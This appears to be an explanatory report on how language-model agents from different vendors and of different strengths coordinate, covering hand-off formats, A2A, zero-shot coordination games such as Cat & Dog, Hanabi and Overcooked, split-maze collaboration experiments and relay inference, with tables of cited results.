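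Some parts of a prompt may carry over between models better than others. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for sorting a tangled group chat into separate conversations. Task instructions tuned on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B also helped Google's Gemma-4-12B in almost every version of the test. When the tuning had changed the layout of the chat instead, Gemma usually did worse than with the original prompt. This is only one task and one pair of models, but it favors plain instructions over formatting that suits one model.

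Staying with one vendor doesn't remove the problem. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates didn't transfer even between models of the same family. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company with more than a dozen products that use language models, advises against evaluating a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it.

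Stored notes can also lose their effect with a different model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), the same added state raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but did not significantly change GLM's or DeepSeek's.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of switching models partway through a series of tasks. One model began a series of linked shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks, and another took over. The second model received the full history, the history without the first model's reasoning, or a summary. The table gives the average percentage of the remaining tasks that the second model completed.

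| First model → second model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

When a strong model handed over to the weak Qwen3.5-4B, removing the strong model's reasoning roughly halved the score. When the weak model handed over to a strong one, removing the reasoning made little difference, and a summary worked best. The pattern was the same within Alibaba's Qwen family as between Qwen and DeepSeek, so the difference in ability seems to matter more than the change of vendor. A vendor that hides its model's reasoning may therefore cause the most harm when that model delegates to a weaker one.

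Part of the effect comes from imitation. In one shopping task, Qwen3.5-4B searched with short phrases and bought the wrong item when given its own history. When given a history from Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed searches and bought the right one, although both histories recorded the same correct purchases. Bad habits spread the same way, and a strong model did worse when it continued from a weak model's history than when it did the whole job itself. Choi and colleagues recommend giving weaker models the full history and summarizing only the weaker model's work when a stronger model takes over.

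The experiment changed the model inside a single agent, and the reasoning was readable in every case. Results may differ when one agent hands work to another, especially if the sender passes on a short message instead of its history.

### A hand-off message with explicit fields

A planner can make up for some of the missing context by stating what the coder needs in fixed fields. For the warehouse job, the message might look like this:

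```json
{
  "goal": "Keep robots out of the cell at row 2, column 5. Count both from 1, starting at the top left.",
  "state": "Start from version 14 of routes.py. The floor map is open as map_id m-7f3c.",
  "evidence": "In test run 112, robot 3 entered the cell at step 41. The log is in runs/112.txt.",
  "open_questions": "May a robot wait in a neighboring cell? Ask before deciding.",
  "acceptance_test": "Run test_blocked_cell.py. All 20 routes must avoid the cell, and every robot must arrive."
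}
```

| Field | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Goal | The coder solves a different problem, for example by swapping the row and the column. |
| State | The coder edits an old version, repeats finished work or can't find the open map. |
| Evidence | The coder has to trust a conclusion because it can't see the reasoning behind it. |
| Open questions | The coder guesses at something the planner hasn't decided. |
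| Acceptance test | The coder marks the task as completed although the program is wrong. |

The evidence field should contain facts the coder can check, such as the test log, rather than the planner's confidence in its diagnosis. The open question fits A2A, where the coder can set the task to "input required" and wait for an answer. These fields are a suggestion based on the failures described above, so operators should test whether they help on their own tasks.

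A2A can carry the whole message as structured data but doesn't require any of these fields. Separate developers can add them through an extension, a published addition to the protocol with its own identifier. If the coder's card marks the extension as required, a planner that doesn't declare support for it receives an error. The planner and coder may still interpret a field differently if they lack a shared convention.

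### Internet of Agents and later platforms

Attempts to connect separately built agents are older than language models. Sander and colleagues trace them to KQML, a language from the early 1990s with fixed message types such as "ask" and "tell", and its successor, FIPA ACL. Each FIPA message had set fields for the sender, receiver and content.

*Internet of Agents* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2024) describes an early shared platform for language-model agents that worked much like a messaging app. A central server kept a register of agents and their skills, and a wrapper around each agent handled its messages. An agent with a task searched the register for partners and opened a group chat, where only one agent could speak at a time. A language model in the wrapper chose the next speaker and decided whether the group should keep talking, assign work, wait for results or finish.

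Agents could also open smaller chats for parts of a task, which reduced the number of connections. A chat with *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of agents, so nine agents in one chat form 36 pairs. If three of them lead the project in one chat, and each leader has a separate chat with two workers, the four chats contain 12 pairs.

When the platform connected two existing agents, AutoGPT and Open Interpreter, the pair won 66% to 76% of comparisons with either agent alone on open-ended tasks. This is good evidence that agents with different software can work on one platform, but weaker evidence for mixing vendors, because the result doesn't separate the effect of different models from that of extra computation.

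In A2A, each agent publishes its own card and works with its partners through tasks, so there is no equivalent of the shared group chat. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how Celia, the assistant built into the operating system on Huawei's phones, uses A2A to give long tasks to agents inside apps, operate the apps through them or ask them for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect with assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, letting users send messages or start calls through the assistant.

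The foundation also lists cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that support A2A agents. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, can host agents built with different software and connect them to agents in other clouds. These examples show that companies use the protocol, but the foundation promotes A2A and gives no failure rates. It also doesn't name the models in the phone system, so it's unclear whether they come from different vendors. The phone agents exchange tasks but don't share files or memory. An operator who wants a shared workspace has to add one, such as the shared folder in Srinivasan and colleagues' harness.

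### Acceptance checks

An operator can start by testing the protocol software. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* mentions a conformance kit for A2A and tests between software written in different programming languages. Passing these tests reveals little about the models, so the operator should also run a few hundred realistic hand-offs from A to B and from B to A. Hand-offs from A to A and from B to B provide a baseline, as self-play scores do in a cross-play matrix.

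Four counts cover most of the problems described above:

- The parse rate is the share of messages that the receiving software can read at the first attempt.
- Rejected tool calls are those that the tool's server refuses. Calls to nonexistent tools and calls with invalid arguments need separate counts, because a model can more easily correct the second kind.
- Lost fields are those that disappear or change on the way. The tester can put a distinctive value in each field and ask the receiver to repeat it in its own words. For the warehouse job, a receiver that answers "row 5, column 2" has failed even though the message parsed.
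- Retries are repeated attempts at the same message or tool call. The tester should also cut the connection on purpose after a job has arrived and count how often the receiver does the work twice.

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If 98% of messages parse and failures are independent, a job with ten hand-offs has only about an 82% chance of avoiding a parsing failure. A short test can easily miss a 2% failure rate. Even 100 hand-offs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. The tester should record first attempts separately from final outcomes, because a harness that retries until every message parses can show a perfect score while the operator pays for the failed attempts.

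## Coordinating without an agreed convention

When a planner sends a coder the coordinates (2, 5), it relies on a convention about which number is the row. It could instead write "row 2, column 5", which takes a few more words but works with any partner. Agents from separate developers often face this choice between an easy signal, which works only if the partner reads it the same way, and one that takes more effort but needs no convention. Research on zero-shot coordination studies the choice in small games where the players can't discuss their signals first.

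### The Cat & Dog game

In the game with the cat, the dog and the light, Hayler and colleagues call the players Alice and Bob. A wall separates them, and only Alice can see the animal. They share a score, which depends on Alice's move and Bob's reply.

| Alice's move | What Bob sees | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the light on | A light that is on | 10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one, 0.5 if Bob declines to guess |
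| Leave the light off | A light that is off | The same |
| Remove the wall, at a cost of 5 | The animal | 5, because Bob can guess correctly |
| End the game | Nothing | 1 |

The light can mean either a cat or a dog, and the two conventions work equally well. Players earn 10 every time if they both use the same convention and lose 10 every time if they use opposite ones.

Suppose Bob always guesses and shares Alice's convention with probability *p*. On average, signalling then earns

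10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 5, so signalling is better only if *p* is above 0.75. The rules of the game favor neither convention, so with a stranger *p* is about 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average.

Bob needs much less confidence than Alice. Once Alice has signalled, it is too late to remove the wall, and Bob can only guess or settle for 0.5. Guessing is better when *p* exceeds 0.525, so Alice can't count on a sensible Bob to decline to guess when her signal is ambiguous.

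### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues posed the general problem in 2020. Several designers build agents that will have to work together in games nobody has specified yet. The designers can't agree on a strategy for each game, but they can agree on a rule for finding strategies. Their proposed rule, Other-Play, looks for the strategy with the highest value of

E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, *J* is their score, and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping "on" and "off". *E* is the average over all such relabelings. Each agent trains on its own relabeled version of the game, so it can't learn to depend on an arbitrary label.

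In Cat & Dog, a strategy that uses the light to mean a cat is paired half the time with a partner that uses the same meaning and half the time with one that uses the opposite, so its expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall earns 5 under any labels, so Other-Play chooses it, just as it chooses the 0.9 lever in the lever game. Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different rule.

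The proof assumes that labels have no meaning, and the method needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance. Neither condition suits language models, which read a description of the game in words. "Cat", "dog", "on" and "off" all have associations, and if every model shared them, one convention might be a safe choice after all.

### Conventions that seem natural to one model

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 associated the light with different animals. Playing Alice, Gemini noted that neither convention was inherently better and that removing the wall was very safe. It signalled anyway, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so the light should mean a cat. Playing Bob, GPT-5.2 decided that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog, because turning it on resembles an active warning. It did not consider declining to guess. Hayler and colleagues conclude that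 each model made an arbitrary choice and then rationalized it as natural.

Gemini at least chose consistently. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Mistral's Ministral-14B turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal contained no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, it did so in only about 5% and nearly always turned the light on instead. GPT-5.2 had no convention for a copy to share. Knowing that the partner runs on the same model can therefore make coordination worse.

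Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They usually removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess when they received a signal as Bob. They too became less careful when told they were playing with a copy.

The researchers also had five models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) write programs that played both roles. In Cat & Dog, the programs averaged 9.8 points in self-play, 2.4 when paired with another program from the same model and −0.5 when paired with programs from other models. Much of the drop therefore happened without any change of vendor. Pairs of programs from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, so they usually had opposite conventions. The same-model figures are rough because there were only three pairs for each model.

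Many of these programs matched signals to meanings by putting both in order, but they disagreed about the order. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they put "off" first and paired it with "cat". In a related game with shapes and colored levers, Grok followed the order in the instructions, so a square meant blue. Gemini sorted the words alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. Even agents that shared an alphabetical rule could fail to match if they read the task in different languages, because "dog" comes after "cat" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

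Shared associations sometimes help. In the game Hint-Guess, one player points out a card in the partner's hand by showing one of its own. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, and the hinter holds a red 1 and a green 3. The hinter can show the green 3 to point out the blue 2, because it would have shown its own red 1 to point out the partner's red 1. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI played this game live with each other and won nearly every round, with a 92% win rate in the hardest type. Human players average about 75% overall. The models didn't need to agree on a code, because the meaning of a hint followed from what a sensible partner would do.

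### Written coordination principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents the same short text, called a coordination-friendly definition. The text instructs the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and doesn't specify a convention itself. The agent checks whether a different but equivalent convention could replace its signal, and whether the two players could swap roles. If either is possible, the agent should do something else.

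Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games of Cat & Dog in each of the 16 possible arrangements. With the definition, they scored a perfect 5 every time. Without it, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. Worked examples from three other games raised that average to 4.8, but some pairs still failed.

The full study has nine tasks. The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed, first without the definition and then with it. In these tests, the models chose each move live instead of writing a program.

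| Task | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Signal an animal or reveal it | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build up a signal over ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | Do the same without knowing which signal the partner sees | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one code is best | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
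| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two codes are equally good | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a passage that fits one player | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that score together | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever when each player has different numbering | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

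Both models had substantial failure rates on seven of the nine tasks, even though each was paired with a copy of itself. The definition reduced failures on six tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Both models did well on the tunnel task, which resembles a real situation in a 2024 video, where two Waymo cars are stuck at a narrow passage because each is trying to let the other go first.

The definition also made agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players can try a signal, see whether it worked and use it for the remaining rounds. Without the definition, Grok averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both revealed the answer every round and scored exactly 50. Grok's failure rate fell from 4% to zero, but it lost nearly half its points, which is worthwhile only if a failure would be very harmful.

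With the definition, Grok failed more often on the bridge but much less severely, so the failure rate alone would make the definition look harmful. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points, and Grok averaged −150 without the definition. With it, the two copies often waited for each other indefinitely, but the average rose to −16.

Among the programs, the definition could also remove a convention that already worked. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs from different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 because they all matched A to card 1 and C to card 2. With the definition, they averaged 7.1, below the 8 points available from the safe option.

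Hayler and colleagues also had a language model improve the definition by repeatedly editing it. They kept a version only if programs written by Grok coordinated well under it in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. The selected version is a single sentence that tells agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It worked better than the original for Grok and brought modest gains when programs from different models played together.

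Neither version helped in a reduced form of Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 which of its cards were 1s, to point out a new red 1. The hint also covered an old yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would hint only at useful cards, so it played the yellow 1 and lost the team's only life. The assumption was reasonable, since many human players follow that rule, but Gemini was not following it. Almost every hint in Hanabi depends on an assumption like this, so telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions gives them little guidance.

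### Changes between model versions

A partner's use of conventions can change when its vendor releases a new model. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro relied on its light signal, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice.

The reasoning setting matters as well. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall at each level of reasoning effort.

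| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made all three models more careful, and Claude Opus 5 changed most. The smaller GPT-5 mini became less careful, and its average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, smaller models more often imagined a shared convention that did not exist.

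Wording can have a similar effect. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, although the payoffs were the same. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it early. Developers should therefore repeat cross-play tests after a change of model version, reasoning effort or task description, even if the agent's solo score has not changed.

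### Programs refined by coding agents

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a second study from November 2026, reached a much more favorable result. Language models had up to two hours to write and improve a program for playing a cooperative game. OpenAI's models worked in Codex, the company's own coding harness, and Anthropic's in Claude Code. In the official test games, each agent's program played only with copies of itself, and no agent had access to the programs its own would later play with. But agents could write stand-in partners for extra tests, as Claude Fable 5.1 did. They were told to aim for the best score with independently written partners and not to depend on a private code. Each model made six separate attempts, with differently worded prompts and no access to earlier work. The final program then played without further calls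 to the model.

One of the games, Overcooked V2, puts two cooks in a kitchen where often only one can see which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some layouts, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In others, the informed cook can show the recipe by starting the dish, or the cooks have to work out a signal as they play. In the second game, Yokai, players inspect and move cards with hidden colors until each color forms a connected group.

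The table compares the programs with two conventional training methods. The Overcooked figures are averages over its six standard layouts, and the Yokai figures are for nine cards with perfect memory. Cross-play here means pairing programs from separate attempts by the same model.

| Method or model | Overcooked V2, self-play | Overcooked V2, cross-play | Yokai, self-play | Yokai, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
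| Self-play training | 171 | −17 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but lost points with unfamiliar partners. The coding agents' programs lost little on average, though some gaps were larger. In one layout where the cooks have to invent a signal, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 in self-play to 120 in cross-play. In a harder version of Yokai with imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.5 in cross-play, while human pairs scored 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games.

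The programs also worked across vendors. In every tested version of both games, programs from different models scored above the best earlier cross-play result for a single training method. The strongest models tended to be the most compatible with each other, and GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. The earlier results were low in Overcooked V2, where the best score on each layout ranged from 7 to 112. Some pairings of different models still scored below their self-play results.

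Although the code was fixed, the programs could adapt during a game. In one program by Claude Fable 5.1, a cook that couldn't see the recipe kept track of 17 possible explanations of its partner's movements, including that they meant nothing, and updated these after each delivery. In another, the informed cook could change its signal up to four times per game, which it did if the pot stayed empty for 20 steps or its partner added the wrong ingredient. Chirra and colleagues also found a program by GPT-6 Astra in which one cook changed its signals and the other changed how it read them.

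### Written conventions in Hanabi

In full Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues tested partners who agree on a written convention but never practice together. They used the beginner's level of the H-Group conventions, which many human players follow. In these conventions, a player's oldest card without a hint is the "chop", the card the player will normally discard next. A hint that includes the chop can mean that the player should save it. Other hints usually mean that the player should play a card.

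The unfamiliar partner was the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that Hanabi players wrote to follow these conventions. When paired with the bot, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 out of 25 without the written conventions and 20.25 with them, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The average rose from 12.09 to 19.98 for GPT-6 Astra's programs and from 7.42 to 18.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

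Written conventions are most useful when the partner is known to follow them and the model is strong enough to implement them. Fable did slightly worse with the conventions than without them (18.17 against 19.34) when it played with other bots, which were trained on records of human games. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna could not turn the rules into a working program, and its self-play score fell from 13.8 to 1.5.

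The programs were still weaker at Hanabi than specialized neural networks, which score above 24 in self-play but only about 4 to 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Chirra and colleagues trained a network through self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as the written program. The resulting agents scored about 24.3 in self-play and almost 22 with the bot, more than the bot scores with itself.

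### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share two researchers, Chirra and Jakob Foerster, but the later one used newer models, let them refine their programs and tested different games. It also dealt only with finished programs, while much of the earlier study concerned live decisions.

To test the effect of refinement directly, Chirra and colleagues had three OpenAI models write programs for ten tasks in a single response, as in the earlier study, and compared these with the refined versions. Refinement improved cross-play in 25 of the 30 comparisons. The agents' first drafts, written in the coding harness before any feedback from test games, beat the single-response programs in only eight comparisons, so the harness alone was not enough.

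The same experiment shows the effect of a stronger model. The table gives cross-play scores on one Overcooked layout, Demo Cook Simple.

| Model | Single response | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 151 | 191 |

Both explanations have support here. Astra was better than Sol under the same conditions, but refinement took Sol past Astra's single response.

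Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appear in both studies. Sol took the risky signal in about nine out of ten Cat & Dog games, yet its Overcooked programs scored only about 12% lower in cross-play than in self-play. The games may account for part of this difference. A cook in Overcooked can see that a signal has failed and try another, while Alice in Cat & Dog has only one chance. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on Cat & Dog, so it isn't known whether two hours of refinement would lead Sol to remove the wall.

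The models might also have known the games from their training data, but memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the results. When asked, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts or describe their coordination problems, but its programs still beat the earlier methods. The two Claude models tested, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, named all six, though no model could draw one exactly. The programs also coordinated well on two new layouts the researchers designed. General knowledge from similar training data could still help models from different vendors make compatible choices.

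The agents' stated goal also matters. When the researchers asked for the highest possible self-play score instead, stronger models produced larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Stronger models were better at both inventing private conventions and avoiding them, so developers should tell an agent when it will work with unfamiliar agents. The stated goal doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because Hayler and colleagues also told their agents to aim for good cross-play.

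Neither study isolates the effect of fixed code. In the earlier study, programs seemed to coordinate worse than live agents, most clearly in Hint-Guess, so writing a program probably doesn't help in itself. It may help only because an agent can test and revise the program before meeting its partner.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested live play between vendors over a longer game in a small Hanabi experiment. Each team had two to five players, one of them Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini. The five-player teams scored about 1.7 points higher than o4-mini alone, although the stronger Grok agent took only a fifth of the turns. Incompatible conventions did not cancel out the benefit of a better player. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and no team had more than one Grok agent. Its scores can't be compared directly with those of Chirra and colleagues, who gave a team zero for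 losing all its lives, because teams in this experiment kept the points they had.

Agents that write code or handle requests for a company usually choose their actions live, so the good results for refined programs may not apply to them. To test this directly, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could play Overcooked V2 and Yokai live, with the same partners their programs had.

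## Coordinating by conversation over longer tasks

In the Cat & Dog game, Alice can't tell Bob what the light means. Most working agents can talk to each other, so they can define their terms and ask about anything unclear. On a longer task, they also have to combine what each of them knows, agree on a plan and notice when they no longer mean the same thing.

### An early negotiation experiment

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. One agent proposed the project, another controlled the budget, and the rest represented groups that would gain from it, oppose it or want limits on it. They had to agree on five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals. Each agent had a secret scoring table and a minimum score. The proposer made the final offer after 24 turns, and the offer succeeded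 if at least five agents, including the proposer and the budget holder, reached their minimum. Only about 55 deals met that condition.

Groups of only GPT-4 agents succeeded in 81% of games, compared with 20% for groups of only GPT-3.5 agents. The rate was 62% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 in the groups that stood to gain, and 50% when it replaced GPT-4 as the proposer. Each condition had only 20 games, so the difference between 62% and 50% could easily be chance.

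GPT-3.5, the weaker model, made basic mistakes that affected the whole group. In the all-GPT-3.5 groups, a quarter of public messages revealed secret scores, and 19% of proposals fell below the proposing agent's own minimum, compared with 1.4% in the all-GPT-4 groups. Both models came from OpenAI, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a weaker model but not of adding a second vendor.

### Two halves of one maze

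Davidson and colleagues tested more models from more vendors on the split maze in which two grok-3 agents confused rows and columns. The main experiments used a six-by-six grid with walls in about 30% of the cells. The agents could use any notation and had up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, trying many possible coordinate systems so that an unusual notation would not count as a mistake.

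Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions. Each model worked alone with the whole map, alone with both half-maps, or with a copy of itself, with each copy holding one half-map. Most models could solve at least part of the maze alone, even from the two half-maps. Nearly all did worse with a copy, a drop they call the collaboration gap. The gap was especially large for small models trained to imitate bigger ones. Pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 97% of the mazes, while pairs of GPT-5 nano agents solved 5%.

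The main score in the study gives credit for partial progress:

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75. This score can make a pair look better than it is. For example, two GPT-4.1 mini agents averaged 0.39 but solved only 1% of the mazes.

The table, from the appendix to Davidson and colleagues' paper, gives the percentage of mazes solved by everyday models from four vendors. The row shows which model spoke first, and the diagonal again shows the self-play scores.

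| First speaker | with Grok 3 Mini | with Gemini 2.5 Flash | with Claude Sonnet 4 | with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 82 | 78 | 82 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 64 | 75 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 54 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 23 |

In five of the six mixed pairs, the two models had different self-play scores, and all five pairs did better when the higher-scoring model spoke first, by 17 points on average. The margins of error for mixed pairs are 7 to 10 points, so the smallest difference (78% against 72%) is weak evidence by itself. Most mixed pairs scored between the self-play scores of their two models. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with Grok or Gemini than with a copy of itself. When Gemini spoke first with Claude, the pair scored 75%, above Gemini's self-play score of 64%, although the margins of error overlap.

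### Same ability, different vendors

A few pairs of models in the full results have nearly equal self-play scores, which allows a rough version of the control for separating vendor from ability. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each solved 23% when paired with a copy of itself, and together they solved 25% or 33%, depending on which model opened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini solved 4% and 1% with copies, and 10% or 7% together. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini, which share a vendor, solved 66% and 67% with copies but only 59% or 54% together.

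These three pairs show no sign that mixing vendors lowers the success rate when the models are equally able. Three pairs is a small sample, however, and one of them made less partial progress when mixed. Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini had average partial-progress scores of 0.32 or 0.28 together, below the 0.36 and 0.39 they reached when each worked with a copy of itself. Davidson and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that a mixed pair can do worse than its weaker member.

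They also suggest that models may work better within their own family, because Flash-Lite improved with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its partner but not with GPT-4.1. Ability could explain this too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was far better at the task than GPT-4.1 (64% against 23% in self-play).

The transcripts are consistent with this. Two language models labeled the disagreements in a sample of conversations from 53 pairings. About half of the conversations contained a disagreement. The odds of one were 40% lower when the conversation was between copies of the same model. Pairing different models from the same vendor had no statistically significant effect.

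### What the first message does

The first speaker matters largely because its message sets the conventions for the rest of the conversation. When o3 opened, it listed every cell on its map by row and column, explained that the numbering started from zero at the top left, asked about two hidden cells and checked its partner's position. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it explained the map symbols and mentioned the cells to its right and below, but proposed no coordinate system.

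The second speaker tends to copy the first. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 agreed, described a few nearby cells and proposed another move to the right. It never sent its whole map, although it did when it spoke first. The pair solved 31% of mazes in this order and 52% when o3 opened.

Davidson and colleagues also measured how well each pair established a shared understanding, a process linguists call grounding. The score is higher when the agents agree on the start and goal, share and combine their maps, and do so early. Across the 53 pairings, it correlated strongly with the result (*r* = 0.69). Progress averaged 0.75 in conversations where the agents planned more than three moves ahead, compared with 0.47 where they went step by step. But planning ahead had no measurable benefit without grounding, and the benefit grew as grounding improved.

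These are correlations, and stronger models are better at both grounding and mazes. The analysis controlled for model strength only in three broad groups. Relay inference, described below, is better evidence because it changes the opening speaker while keeping the later agents the same.

The rule "let the strongest model open" has exceptions. GPT-5 mini is much better at the task than GPT-4.1, yet the pair solved 54% when GPT-4.1 opened and 36% when GPT-5 mini did. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in self-play, but when paired with Flash-Lite, Flash solved 53% as the opener and Pro solved 34%. Davidson and colleagues attribute the second case to Pro's short messages, which were enough for a copy of Pro but explained too little for a weaker partner. Operators should therefore test both orders before choosing an opener, and the model that explains itself most fully is likely to do well.

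### Relay inference

If most of the benefit comes from the opening, a strong model may not have to stay for the whole conversation. Davidson and colleagues tested this with a method they call relay inference:

1. The strong model o3 and a weak model start a maze together, with o3 speaking first.
2. The researchers freeze the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns.
3. A second copy of the weak model takes over from o3 and receives the conversation so far.
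4. The two weak agents finish the maze.

When the freeze comes after two turns, o3 has sent only one message and seen only its own half of the map, so it can't have revealed the route. Two GPT-4.1 mini agents had an average progress score of 0.39 without help, while o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened and stayed to the end. A single opening message from o3 closed much of that gap. It also helped pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents, so the benefit extended to another vendor's model.

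The reverse arrangement, in which two weak agents started and o3 later replaced one of them, worked less well. The longer the weak agents had talked, the less o3 could improve the result, and it struggled once they had exchanged more than four messages. Davidson and colleagues suspect that o3 was imitating the style of the conversation it joined. The strong models in Choi and colleagues' experiment had the same trouble after taking over from weak ones.

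Operators can use relay inference to spend less by having an expensive model write the first message of each job and a cheaper one continue, even if the partner belongs to another company. The experiment used one strong model and two weak ones from 2025, and newer small models may already write good enough first messages that relay inference would help them little.

### Exchanging probabilities

A full account of what each agent knows can be too long to send or for the partner to use. The shortest alternative is to send only a recommended action, but this doesn't show how sure the agent is. Shi, Hussing and colleagues studied what agents gain by sending probabilities instead in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026).

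They begin with a puzzle that shows how information gets lost. In a small version, Alice knows two facts, *x* and *z*, and Bob knows one, *y*. Each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The probability that "go" is the right decision is

0.5 + 0.20*x* + 0.15*xy* + 0.10*xyz*

Suppose *x* = +1, *y* = −1 and *z* = +1. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the agents should stop. If they exchange only actions, the conversation goes wrong:

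- Alice doesn't know *y*, so the last two terms average to zero. The estimate is 0.70, and Alice recommends "go".
- Bob infers that *x* is +1, gets 0.55 and also recommends "go".
- Alice learns nothing from this, because Bob would have recommended "go" for either value of *y* (0.55 or 0.85). Alice repeats "go", which is wrong.

If they exchange probabilities, Alice sends 0.70 and Bob sends 0.55. Alice can now tell that *y* is −1, calculates 0.45 and stops. With these numbers, exchanging actions leads to the wrong decision in a quarter of cases, while exchanging exact probabilities never does.

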